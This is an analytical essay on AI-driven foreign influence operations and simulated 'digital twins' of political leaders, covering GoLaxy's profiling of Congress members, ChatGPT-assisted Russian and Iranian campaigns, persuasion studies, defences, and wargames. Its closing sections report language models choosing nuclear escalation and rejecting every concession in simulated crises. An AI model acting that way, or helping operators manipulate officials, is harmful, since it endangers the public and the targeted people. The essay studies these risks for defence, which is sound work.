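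According to an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), GoLaxy had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes all 117 as Republicans, a detail missing from the other accounts. It says the company gathered millions of data points from social platforms, built psychological profiles and used generative AI to tailor content to them.

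Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that GoLaxy allegedly used invented online personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and against opponents of Hong Kong's national security law. Axios could not verify the documents, which were not yet public. The Tribune essay places the company's active operations only in the Indo-Pacific and says GoLaxy denied collecting data aimed at US officials. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, but Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control.

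According to these accounts, GoLaxy profiled people, tailored messages to them and produced content that, in the researchers' words, "adapts in real-time". The accounts do not describe a simulator that predicts what a particular politician will decide, and they do not measure whether tailored messages worked better than generic ones. Company documents can also describe what a firm hopes to sell, not just what it can do.

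### Does China have digital twins of every member of Congress?

In July 2026 Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, said that "the Chinese government has already deployed digital twins of every member of Congress". The quotation is from The Hill, as reproduced in *GOP Rep*, a Drudge Retort post by C0RI0LANUS (2026). She offered no evidence, as Garely notes in *Has China cloned your congressman?*, a Spectator commentary that takes the danger seriously. She was campaigning at the time for mandatory background checks on House staff, as Green (2026) reported in *Cammack says there is 'absolutely' foreign interference on Capitol Hill*.

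The public evidence supports a much weaker claim. The GoLaxy documents point to profiles, not digital twins, and cover at least 117 of the 535 members of Congress (about 22%). The company's relationship with the government also remains unclear.

There is better evidence that somebody could build such twins. Garely describes a 2025 paper, *Toward a digital twin of US Congress*, in which American researchers gave language models the tweets of serving members. The models wrote tweets that were hard to tell from real ones, and the researchers also used them to predict votes and identify members who might break with their party. This makes Cammack's claim plausible, but it isn't evidence that China has built them. A model trained on a politician's tweets learns the public image that she and her staff have created, which may not reflect how she decides in private.

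### The operations that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign. Nothing in the published reports suggests that either campaign modelled individuals.

The Russian operators worked mainly in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they set up a fake research centre and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. But they used it mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

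The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, mostly in small and midsize outlets. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft pitches to editors. Those pitches were the closest either campaign came to trying to influence particular people, and pitching editors is ordinary practice for freelance writers. OpenAI said both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

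OpenAI found that the Russian operators took credit for events they had not caused. If staff exaggerate their results to please their superiors, a model that learns from those results will get worse at predicting what works.

### Changing many minds or one

Sceptics argue that most influence operations change few minds, with or without AI. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), DiResta, who studies online propaganda, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but it is unclear whether these campaigns influence public opinion. The social media comments in the Iranian campaign drew few likes or replies. In an earlier case, OpenAI found that a China-linked campaign against American data centres had no meaningful reach beyond its own accounts.

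The most direct evidence on the sceptics' side is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment. It is closer to a real influence operation than the laboratory studies, whose participants agree to a conversation and report their opinions immediately afterwards. Outside the laboratory, an operator has to get people's attention, and those people also hear from the operator's opponents. Effects also fade; when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

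Average effects on the public are weak evidence about attempts to influence one official. Suppose a favourable decision by an official is worth €50 million to a foreign company. A model that makes that decision one percentage point more likely is worth €500,000 to the company on average. In a national campaign, making each voter one percentage point more likely to choose a side would change the result only if the vote was very close. An operator can also spend months studying one official, which would be far too expensive to do for each of a million voters.

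He may not need to influence a particular official. If any one of 117 would do, he can use a model to choose whom to approach, and the formula for messages also applies to people. The highest of 117 forecasts would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between forecasts and people's actual receptiveness is only 0.2, the person with the highest forecast would be about half a standard deviation more receptive than average. With a correlation of 0.8, that person would be about two standard deviations more receptive. He gains more from choosing the person than from choosing the message if people differ more in how receptive they are than messages differ in how well they work.

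People have tried to deceive individual officials through impersonation. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes a deepfake used to goad a US senator into statements that would be useful as propaganda. People briefed on the FBI's investigation suspected the Russian government. In another case, someone used fake recordings of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice on government officials and three foreign ministers. A model that predicted how the senator would respond to provocation could have helped the people behind the first attempt, but The Cipher Brief's report doesn't mention one.

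One politician's reaction also gave the Russian campaign much of its reach. The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. After a Polish news report about one event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland. OpenAI says the campaign appears to be the widest-reaching influence operation it has found. The operators exploited a well-known historical grievance and did not need a digital twin of the politician to do so.

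The concern about individual officials therefore rests mainly on the value of success, since no published experiment appears to have measured how much a model helps to influence them. Officials may be harder to persuade than volunteers, because they often have firm views and advisers who can object. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, personalised GPT-4's advantage was no longer statistically significant on topics where opinions were strongest. The estimate was still a 64% increase in the odds, so the experiment was too small to show that strong opinions protect people. A failed approach can also expose the whole operation, which is a greater risk with an official than with an anonymous voter.

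### Defences

Research on cognitive security has tested ways to protect the public more than ways to protect officials. Two papers cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* report some success. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a little instruction helps, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that models are less persuasive when people see them as biased. Neither defence depends on whether the message is personalised.

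Telling people they are talking to an AI may not be enough to protect them from its influence. Participants in Salvi and colleagues' debates recognised GPT-4 about three-quarters of the time, and those who believed their opponent was an AI moved towards its position more than those who believed it was a person. This is only a correlation. People may find it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have taken good arguments as a sign of AI. In the experiment with psychological profiles, messages matched to people's profiles kept their advantage even when the researchers disclosed that an AI had written them.

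AI seems to persuade mainly by making factual claims, which fact-checkers can test. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and that the methods that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate. But fact-checks usually come late. Some of the Russian campaign's fakes had spread widely before fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

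AI companies can ban the accounts of people who break their rules on manipulation. OpenAI was able to do this because the operators did so much of their work, including their internal reports, on its service. Bans don't work against anyone who runs an open model on their own computers. According to Axios, GoLaxy used an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Governments can investigate campaigns and warn the people targeted. In the United States, the Foreign Malign Influence Center, an intelligence office, used to coordinate this work. Nextgov's *Inside America's next information war* (2025) reports that a reorganisation moved its functions into two other offices. The background checks that Cammack wants would help against infiltrators in congressional offices, but they would not stop anyone from building a model from speeches and votes.

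Some of the most useful precautions for officials work no matter how well an attacker knows the official. Calling back on a known number defeats an impersonator even if he has a perfect model of the person he calls. Requiring a second signature also makes a model less useful. Suppose a model doubles an operator's chance of swaying any one official from 10% to 20%. If two officials must agree and they decide independently, his chance of swaying both rises only from 1% to 4%. The protection is weaker if both rely on the same adviser or false document.

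Personalised AI can also help defend against influence operations. The survey of persuasion research describes conversations in which GPT-4 responded to people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by about 21%, and the effect was still present two months later. Officials might also benefit from rehearsing responses to the approaches that their digital twins predict would work on them, but no published trial appears to have tested this.

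## How are political leaders being simulated?

Governments profiled foreign leaders long before anyone could simulate them. In 1943 the Office of Strategic Services, the US wartime intelligence agency, asked the psychoanalyst Walter Langer to study Adolf Hitler. Langer's team relied on published material and interviews with people who had known Hitler. Langer listed eight ways Hitler's career might end and considered suicide the most plausible. Hitler killed himself two years later. This was only one forecast, though, and a random choice among the eight had a one-in-eight chance of being right.

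In 1978 a CIA unit led by the psychiatrist Jerrold Post profiled Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, and Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president. President Jimmy Carter studied the profiles before mediating between the two men at Camp David. The profiles contrasted Sadat's interest in broad goals and his place in history with Begin's attention to detail and wording. The talks produced an agreement and Carter later praised the profiles, but nobody knows whether he would have done worse without them.

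Other profiles were wrong. In 1993, members of the US Congress heard about a CIA profile that described Haiti's exiled president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, as mentally unstable. Journalists later found no record of the psychiatric treatment it mentioned.

The political psychologist Margaret Hermann made profiling more systematic by scoring leaders' words. Her method covers seven traits, including distrust of others, need for power and conceptual complexity. To score conceptual complexity, a coder counts words that allow for exceptions, such as "perhaps", and words that don't, such as "always". A leader who uses 60 of the first kind and 40 of the second scores 60%. Hermann preferred interviews to speeches because speechwriters write the speeches. Researchers later used software to do the counting.

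Analysts use the scores to classify leaders by how they handle constraints and whether they are open to outside information. Braito and Ežerskytė, of the International Team for the Study of Security Verona, list the resulting styles as activist, strategic, pragmatic and opportunist, each with two subtypes. Hermann found that her profiles of 21 leaders agreed closely with ratings by journalists and former officials who had dealt with them. This suggests that the scores capture how a leader comes across, but it does not test whether the scores predict what the leader will do.

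### Seven leaders in one crisis

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, has turned such expert judgements into digital twins of leaders. Its platform simulates several leaders at once and lets them react to each other. HCSS's *ARENA* (2026) describes each simulated leader as a generative agent, a program that uses generative AI to act as a character. Each agent has a five-layer psychological profile that draws on ratings by political psychologists.

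HCSS's *Know Thy Enemy, Know Thyself* (2026) applies the platform to a hypothetical ceasefire in Ukraine. It simulates the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and NATO. Each run begins with one of four triggers that break the ceasefire. Before the leaders can contain the situation, one of four outside shocks occurs. The shocks include a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a cyberattack on Europe's power grid. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations of trigger and shock ten times, for a total of 160 runs.

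Each trigger and each shock appears in 40 runs, so they can separate the effects of the two. They found that the shock could dramatically change the course of the crisis, and that the middle of a crisis mattered more than what set it off. They describe a crisis over Taiwan as particularly dangerous. But the comparison between triggers and shocks depends on which events they chose. A blockade of Taiwan would itself be a world crisis, so it might have a larger effect than a border incident no matter who was in power.

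In many runs, Russia gained the upper hand when Ukraine's supporters disagreed among themselves. The simulated leaders also responded differently to the same circumstances, in line with their own styles and beliefs. HCSS draws seven recommendations for NATO and European policymakers from these results.

The simulated leaders behave differently partly because the researchers gave them different profiles. A language model's training data also includes a great deal about Vladimir Putin, so an agent given only his name may behave recognisably like him. Researchers could test what the psychologists' ratings add by running the same crisis with the names alone, and then with the profiles swapped between leaders.

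Asking more experts would remove only some of the error in the ratings. Suppose each expert's rating of a leader's appetite for risk has a typical error of 1 point, and half of the variance comes from errors that all the experts share, perhaps because they read the same biographies. The typical error of the average rating would then never fall below about 0.71 points (the square root of one half), however many experts the researchers consulted.

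Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of how often the simulator makes a given choice. If a simulated leader escalates in seven of ten runs, a 95% confidence interval for the simulator's underlying rate is about 35% to 93%. If it escalates in 28 of 40, the interval is about 53% to 83%. More runs would give a more precise estimate of the simulator's behavior, but they would not make that behavior any closer to the real leader's.

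Errors accumulate across leaders as they do over a series of decisions. If each of seven agents has a 90% chance of matching its leader's next move, and the errors are independent, all seven match only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). One wrong move can also change the situation every other agent faces.

HCSS states that "ARENA is not a forecasting tool" and offers its findings as hypotheses for others to challenge and replicate. It uses repeated runs to show the range of ways a crisis could unfold. That is a reasonable use of an unproven simulator, since planners can benefit from considering a possibility that never happens. But the recommendations assume that the simulated leaders roughly resemble the real ones. Readers may also treat "Russia gains the upper hand" as a prediction despite the disclaimer.

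### A Russia without Putin's temperament

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University tried a simpler approach and had ChatGPT play Russia against people (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The NATO players were 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 member countries. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard, with an escort from Russia's Northern Fleet. Both sides made an opening move at the same time and then responded to each other. The NATO players had 30 minutes per turn to agree by majority on a joint response. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, although individual countries could still act.

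The prompt for ChatGPT assigned weights to Russian institutions and gave Putin's regime the largest. It also set a penalty for escalation, calculated as the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. Each turn, the model had to weigh these factors and produce a single national decision. A gamemaster checked its moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

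When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged footage that portrayed the boarding as aggression, and started deniable underwater operations. These moves split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the argument in public. The attachés, and four Russia specialists who reviewed the game afterwards, recognised the ambiguity and deniability of the moves from real Russian conduct.

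The specialists recognised much less of Russia's leadership in the model's behaviour. The model never made a nuclear threat, never acted disproportionately or emotionally, and did not use direct contact between heads of state. One specialist found it logical and measured, which the Kremlin is not always thought to be. Another compared real Russian escalation to a repeated game of chicken, which hardly appeared in the model's play. The specialists also found that the model lacked the suspicion with which Russian leaders often interpret even well-intentioned Western actions.

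Wolfe attributes much of this to the prompt, which rewarded caution and contained nothing about Putin's decision-making style or tolerance for risk. The game therefore tested what a general model does when told to act for the Russian state, but it did not test a digital twin of Putin. The result fits the "hyper-rationality" that Park and colleagues found in digital twins playing economic games.

The prompt let the weights change. For example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's rose by 0.1 if diplomatic backlash grew. Wolfe found that such small adjustments made no meaningful difference to the model's behaviour. To see why, suppose three institutions score two possible moves from 0 to 10.

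| Institution and weight | Restrained move | Confrontation |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership (0.5) | 8 | 5 |
| Foreign ministry (0.3) | 8 | 3 |
| Defence ministry (0.2) | 4 | 9 |
| **Weighted total** | **7.2** | **5.2** |
| **Total with 0.1 more for the defence ministry** | **7.6** | **6.1** |

The restrained move still wins easily, and the decision would change only if the defence ministry's weight rose by more than 0.4. A language model may not calculate this sum when given the weights in a prompt, but small changes to them are unlikely to make a cautious player reckless. Wolfe proposes a behavioural profile of the leader and much larger shifts after specific events, such as a sharp rise in risk tolerance after a perceived humiliation.

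The model's Russia was also too efficient. It produced well-coordinated plans every turn, with none of the corruption, supply problems and distorted reports that hamper real Russian operations. The model got some facts wrong too. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell there, and it cited a maritime safety convention as the basis for a "Scientific Safety Zone". The Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. The game used ChatGPT 4.0, which is well behind the best models of 2026, so a newer model might avoid these mistakes.

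Some wargamers doubt that better models would solve the underlying problem. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that language models lack the grudges, personal preferences and forgetfulness that people bring to a game. She adds that professional wargames have rarely used them as independent players outside experiments. Grudges seem easier to add, since a profile can describe them. Matching the limits of a leader's knowledge is harder, because a model draws on far more information than even a well-informed official and has to respond without using what the leader does not know.

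### What intelligence services are doing

The CIA is the best-known intelligence service to simulate leaders. In January 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the agency had built a chatbot that let its analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The agency has published no figures on how well these match the real leaders. Analysts may also trust the chatbot more than they should, because a language model can imitate a politician's style well, as models have done with tweets by members of Congress, and still be wrong about that person's decisions.

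Balakrishnan and colleagues mention the CIA's attempts in their study of strategic warning, which treats individual decisions as a challenge separate from the general shortage of data. They point out that a forecaster must also account for advisers, dissenters within the government and a leader's psychological instability. Sometimes the decisive person is someone no agency would think to model, like the Tunisian fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. Some experts they interviewed were deeply sceptical that AI would ever identify the moment a conflict breaks out.

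To improve the simulations, the researchers propose that the US and UK governments collect "mental model data" on the beliefs, biases, emotional responses and reasoning of important decision-makers. They would also like records of tens of thousands of conflicts and other episodes of instability, since most existing collections hold a few hundred at most. Such records would mainly help predict what leaders do in general, and Centaur's results suggest that this may not carry over to a particular leader. The researchers want analysts to compare the outputs of several models and treat each as one piece of evidence rather than as finished intelligence.

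*NEURINT in the Age of Generative Agentic AI* (Giordano and Annett, 2026), a proposal from the US National Defense University, calls for a discipline of "neurocognitive intelligence" that would build "cognitive digital twins" of leadership teams and hostile networks. One AI agent would analyse political discourse, another would model leaders' psychology, and others would follow cultural narratives and social media. A supervising system would combine their work and update it as new information arrived. The data sources the paper lists are mainly intelligence reports, media, economic indicators and communications metadata, with no brain measurements despite the discipline's name.

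The twins would estimate how likely a leader is to respond in different ways and help analysts identify escalation thresholds, vulnerabilities and "opportunities for influence". Giordano and Annett want to use this knowledge to manipulate targets before any hostile act, for instance by dividing an organisation or changing an adversary's calculations.

The essay recommends stating the uncertainty of every assessment, challenging each assessment with competing models, requiring human review of consequential decisions, and validating the twins independently. It reports no results from a working system, and its disclaimer says it does not necessarily reflect the views of the university or the US government.

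Supporters of such tools also hope they will help governments understand their rivals. James and Brahimi (2025) write in *How AI with 'nurtured consciousness' could transform warfare* that a US Army initiative and a NATO foresight programme both consider AI simulation of adversaries critical. They argue that a model needs to learn the history and culture behind a decision. For example, a Chinese commander influenced by the 1979 war with Vietnam might be cautious in mountains, and a model trained on Chinese military memoirs could learn this.

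The example is plausible, but showing that the memoirs improve forecasts would require a record of such commanders' decisions. James and Brahimi accept that developers should validate their systems against observed behaviour, but they report no such test. James is a founding partner of a firm that invests in military AI companies.

### Why a leader's digital twin is hard to check

A leader makes few decisions in crises, and each happens only once, so it is hard to test how well a digital twin predicts them. Suppose that always guessing the leader's most common response would be right 60% of the time, and the twin 80%. Researchers would need about 42 decisions to have an 80% chance of showing, by the usual standard of statistical significance, that the twin is better than the guess. If the leader faces three a year, that would take 14 years. By then the leader may have left office or changed,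 and developers will have replaced the model many times.

Researchers could reach 42 decisions sooner by pooling six from each of seven leaders. This would test the method, but it could not show that any one leader's twin works. If all seven leaders were reacting to the same crises, the 42 decisions would also provide less information than 42 independent ones.

Language models are trained on accounts of past crises, which makes those crises unreliable test cases, even though they seem more plentiful. A model can correctly answer what Nikita Khrushchev will do about the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 because its training data includes the fact that he withdrew them. *Simulating U.S. Presidents for a Friendly Chat* (2026) applies generative AI to the study of political history, where this problem is greatest because historians have described the presidents' main decisions many times. Changing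 the names and places may not help if the model still recognises the story.

Expert ratings can also give away the outcome that a simulation is meant to predict. A psychologist who rates Putin's tolerance for risk today knows that he invaded Ukraine in 2022. A twin that uses this rating may then "predict" the invasion even if its language model has read nothing about it. A fair test on a past crisis would need both ratings and training data from before the crisis began.

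Testing on future events avoids both problems. Developers could freeze a model, record its forecasts with a date, and score each one once the outcome is known. A standard measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast that a leader will escalate scores 0.09 if he does and 0.49 if he doesn't. The twin would need to score better than both human experts and the same language model without the profile.

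Developers could collect these forecasts faster for routine decisions, such as vetoes, appointments and reactions to new sanctions. Accuracy on these decisions would be encouraging, but it might not carry over to a crisis, when a leader has less time and much more to lose.

A twin can also predict a leader's preference correctly but get the government's action wrong. Suppose the twin is right 90% of the time about which of two options the leader prefers, and the government carries out that preference 80% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the twin correctly predicts the government's action 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, because two errors can cancel out). During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers on the island shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, which even a perfect model of Khrushchev would not have predicted.

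Developers lack a record to check the simulated behaviour against, so they tend to ask experts whether it looks realistic, as the George Mason researchers did. Wolfe acknowledges that validating an AI adversary's accuracy remains "inherently difficult". If specialists believe that humiliation makes Putin reckless, they will find a model more realistic once its prompt includes that belief, whether or not it is true. Hiding which model produced each transcript would make experts less biased towards a particular system, but they would still be comparing the transcripts with their own idea of the leader.

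Governments that act on a forecast also make it harder to check. If a country reinforces its border because a model predicted an attack, and no attack comes, the prediction may have been wrong or the reinforcement may have deterred the attack.

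## Would better prediction of leaders make war more or less likely?

Governments sometimes go to war because one misjudges how much the other will tolerate, so a model that predicted leaders accurately could prevent some wars. A model could also cause wars if governments trusted it more than its accuracy justified.

The argument that better prediction would prevent wars starts with why wars happen at all. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so two governments should both prefer a settlement that reflects their chances of winning. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. The first is that each side hides how strong it is and how much loss it would accept, and has reason to mislead the other. The second is that one side may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep to a deal.

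Fearon illustrates the first answer with the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. But a government that was bluffing would have given the same warning, and Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon shows that the other side learns nothing from an announcement when making it has no downside, because even a government that would give way does best to sound determined.

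A forecast does not depend on the other side's honesty, so it could succeed where the Russian warning failed. A government could also consult a simulator without disclosing its plans. In 1914 the German chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do because he did not want to reveal how strongly Germany backed Austria.

### A worked example

Suppose two governments, A and B, dispute a divisible prize worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the winner would take the whole prize. War costs A 0.1. It costs B an amount that only B knows, with every value between 0 and 0.4 equally likely. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

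If war would cost B an amount *c*, fighting is worth 0.5 − *c* to B on average. B therefore accepts any demand up to 0.5 + *c*. If A demands 0.5 + *d*, B fights whenever its cost is below *d*, which has a probability of *d*/0.4, or 2.5*d*. A gets 0.5 + *d* if B accepts and 0.4 on average if they fight, so its average result is

(0.5 + *d*)(1 − 2.5*d*) + 0.4 × 2.5*d* = 0.5 + 0.75*d* − 2.5*d*²

This is largest when *d* is 0.15. A therefore demands 0.65, and war follows 37.5% of the time. A could avoid all risk of war by demanding 0.5, but it would then get 0.5 instead of an average of 0.556.

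The table shows how the result changes with A's knowledge.

| What A knows about B's cost | Chance of war | A gets on average | B gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it is between 0 and 0.4 | 37.5% | 0.556 | 0.378 |
| Whether it is above or below 0.2 | 12.5% | 0.606 | 0.378 |
| The exact cost | 0% | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| An estimate that is 0.05 too high or too low, treated as exact | 50% | 0.527 | 0.323 |
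| The same estimate, used with a safety margin | 0% | 0.656 | 0.344 |

A crude but reliable forecast prevents two thirds of the wars and leaves B no worse off on average. An exact forecast prevents all of them, but A then demands everything B would concede, as the seller did in the earlier price example, and B gets only what it could have expected from fighting.

### Why false confidence can be worse than ignorance

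In the fourth row, government A trusts its model completely and demands exactly the most the model predicts B will give, like the seller who charged exactly the forecast price. When the estimate is too high, A asks for slightly more than B will give, and B fights. If the estimate is too high as often as it is too low, war follows half the time.

Making the errors smaller does not solve this, because a small error at the limit of what B will accept causes the same war as a large one. As the errors shrink towards zero, A's average result approaches 0.55, which is still below the 0.556 it would get by ignoring the model.

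Wars that result from trusting a faulty estimate are also more destructive. When A knows only the range, B fights only if war would cost it less than 0.15, and the average cost to B in those wars is 0.075. When A trusts a faulty estimate, it can push B into fighting even if war would cost B a lot, so the average cost to B rises to 0.2. The expected loss from war, which accounts for both sides' costs and how often they fight, more than doubles, from 0.066 to 0.15.

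As in the price example, a safety margin fixes the problem. If A demands 0.05 less than the estimate suggests, but never less than 0.5, it always avoids war and gets 0.656 on average. This works only if A knows that the error never exceeds 0.05, and leaders make too few crisis decisions for anyone to establish such a limit for a digital twin.

A forecast can also lead a government into a dispute it would otherwise have avoided. Suppose A already holds 0.6 of the prize, and B would not start a war to change that. Without a model, A's best demand for more would bring it only 0.556 on average, so A leaves things as they are and there is no war. With an exact forecast, A demands more whenever B's cost is above 0.1, which is three quarters of the time, and B always gives way. If A treats the faulty estimate as exact, it demands more whenever the estimate is above 0.1, and war follows about 44%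 of the time.

In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, a policy brief on nuclear strategy, Calabria (2026) fears this kind of overconfidence. He argues that AI could persuade leaders that an enemy's nuclear forces are more vulnerable to a first strike than they are, and that a more capable system may make fewer routine errors yet mislead more convincingly. This fits the example, since a government is more likely to drop its safety margin when a model has usually been right.

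### Wars that a forecast of the leader would not prevent

A digital twin of a leader might reveal how much loss he will accept in a war, but not how strong his government's military is. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. He had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses, and Japan could not reveal what it knew without losing the advantage. The tsar might have learned from a good model of the Japanese leaders that they would attack, but he would not have learned that his own forces were weaker than he thought.

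Prediction also does little about Fearon's second cause of war, the inability to make a credible promise. Suppose B is growing stronger and promises never to use its strength against A. Even if a model correctly predicts that B's current leader is sincere, he or a successor may break the promise once B has the power to demand more. A forecast that B will break its promise could lead A to attack while A still has the advantage.

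Better forecasts might still shorten wars that have already begun. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives*, describe a common theme in research since Fearon, which is that the two sides have to learn about each other before they can find suitable terms, and that conflict may be part of how they learn. A reliable model could replace some of that learning, though its reliability would still have to be proven.

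### How the target's reaction could cause escalation

The calculations so far assume that B does not know about A's model. If B does know, it has reason to fear the model, because an exact forecast lowers B's average share from 0.378 to 0.300. Like a negotiator, B can try to become harder to predict by refusing some acceptable demands at random, but here each refusal means war.

B could also act before A uses the forecast. Suppose B would suffer losses of 0.3 in a war. If A can predict this, it will leave B with 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If attacking first would raise B's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, an immediate attack is worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so B does better by attacking. A could prevent this by offering B more than 0.3, but B would have to trust A not to withdraw the offer once the chance for a surprise attack had passed.

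If models can expose bluffs, governments may stop bluffing, which would remove one source of miscalculation. But a bluff can also change what a leader will do after the model has made its prediction. Fearon notes that leaders make threats credible partly by ensuring that they would suffer politically if they backed down. A leader who was bluffing at first may therefore carry out the threat.

Suppose the same B, whose cost of war is 0.3, publicly vows to reject any demand above 0.6. Before the vow, A's model correctly estimated that B would concede up to 0.8. If breaking the vow would cost B's leader the equivalent of 0.1, B will now concede at most 0.7, and A's estimate is out of date. A dismisses the vow as a bluff and demands 0.8, so B fights.

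A government that trusts its simulator may also discount genuine warnings. Its rival then has to do something more drastic to be believed, such as mobilising troops. Fearon explains that a signal is convincing only if a less determined government would hesitate to send it, and that running a real risk of war meets this condition. The rival could therefore have to run a greater risk of war to correct a wrong forecast.

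If both sides have simulators, the two forecasts can be incompatible. Suppose two sides have even odds of winning a war over a prize worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. Both would then accept any division that gives them more than 0.4. A's simulator predicts that B will settle for 0.3, and B's predicts the same about A. Each holds out for 0.7 and takes the other's refusal as a bluff. The same thing happens when they disagree about who would win. In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100 and war would cost each $20. If both are certain of victory, neither will accept less than $80.

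Fearon points out that fully rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, each can infer that the other may know something they don't. Two governments that compared their models' forecasts could learn from the difference. But they would probably keep the forecasts secret, because sharing them would also reveal what each hoped to gain.

Time pressure makes all of these errors harder to catch. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, overwhelm them with information and speed up escalation during a crisis. Human review offers little protection if a government needs a day to question a forecast but has to respond in ten minutes.

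No documented war or crisis appears to have begun because of a digital twin. These routes follow from the incentives in the examples, and their likelihood depends on how much governments come to rely on such models.

### What language models add to the leaders they play

A simulated leader's behaviour comes partly from the underlying language model. If that model tends to escalate or to compromise, the simulated leader may do the same, even when the real leader would not.

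In 2024 Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models each run eight fictional countries through 14 turns of a simulation. All five showed some tendency to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict. That year, Lamparth and colleagues also compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to the summary in Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. These models are now old, but a digital twin that also failed to represent such differences would be of little use.

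Payne's own experiment used newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

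At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a random accident built into the game raised it to the maximum.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they took, a return to the starting positions, made up 6.9% of choices. After one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be a threat, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

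The outcome also seemed to depend heavily on the language model. In a crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear strike, and the game ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played both sides of the same crisis, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Each result comes from a single game, so chance may explain part of the difference. But two governments that built twins of the same leader on different language models could receive opposite forecasts.

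### When a record of restraint misleads

Payne's tournament also tested prediction directly by having the models forecast each other's moves. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000. GPT-5.2's missed by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Some steps on this scale are much larger than others, so the averages give only a rough idea of how serious the errors were.

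GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in these games when there was no deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its median peak escalation rose from 175, the level of nuclear posturing, to 900, beyond the threat of a strategic strike. Its opponents kept predicting restraint. In one game, Claude was far ahead on the second-to-last turn and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won.

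A forecast of a real leader could fail in the same way. He may have given way in ten disputes because he could tolerate losing them, and a model that learns only that pattern will wrongly predict that he'll give way when a loss would be intolerable. Only some scenarios in Payne's games had deadlines, so the change could also reflect other features of those scenarios.

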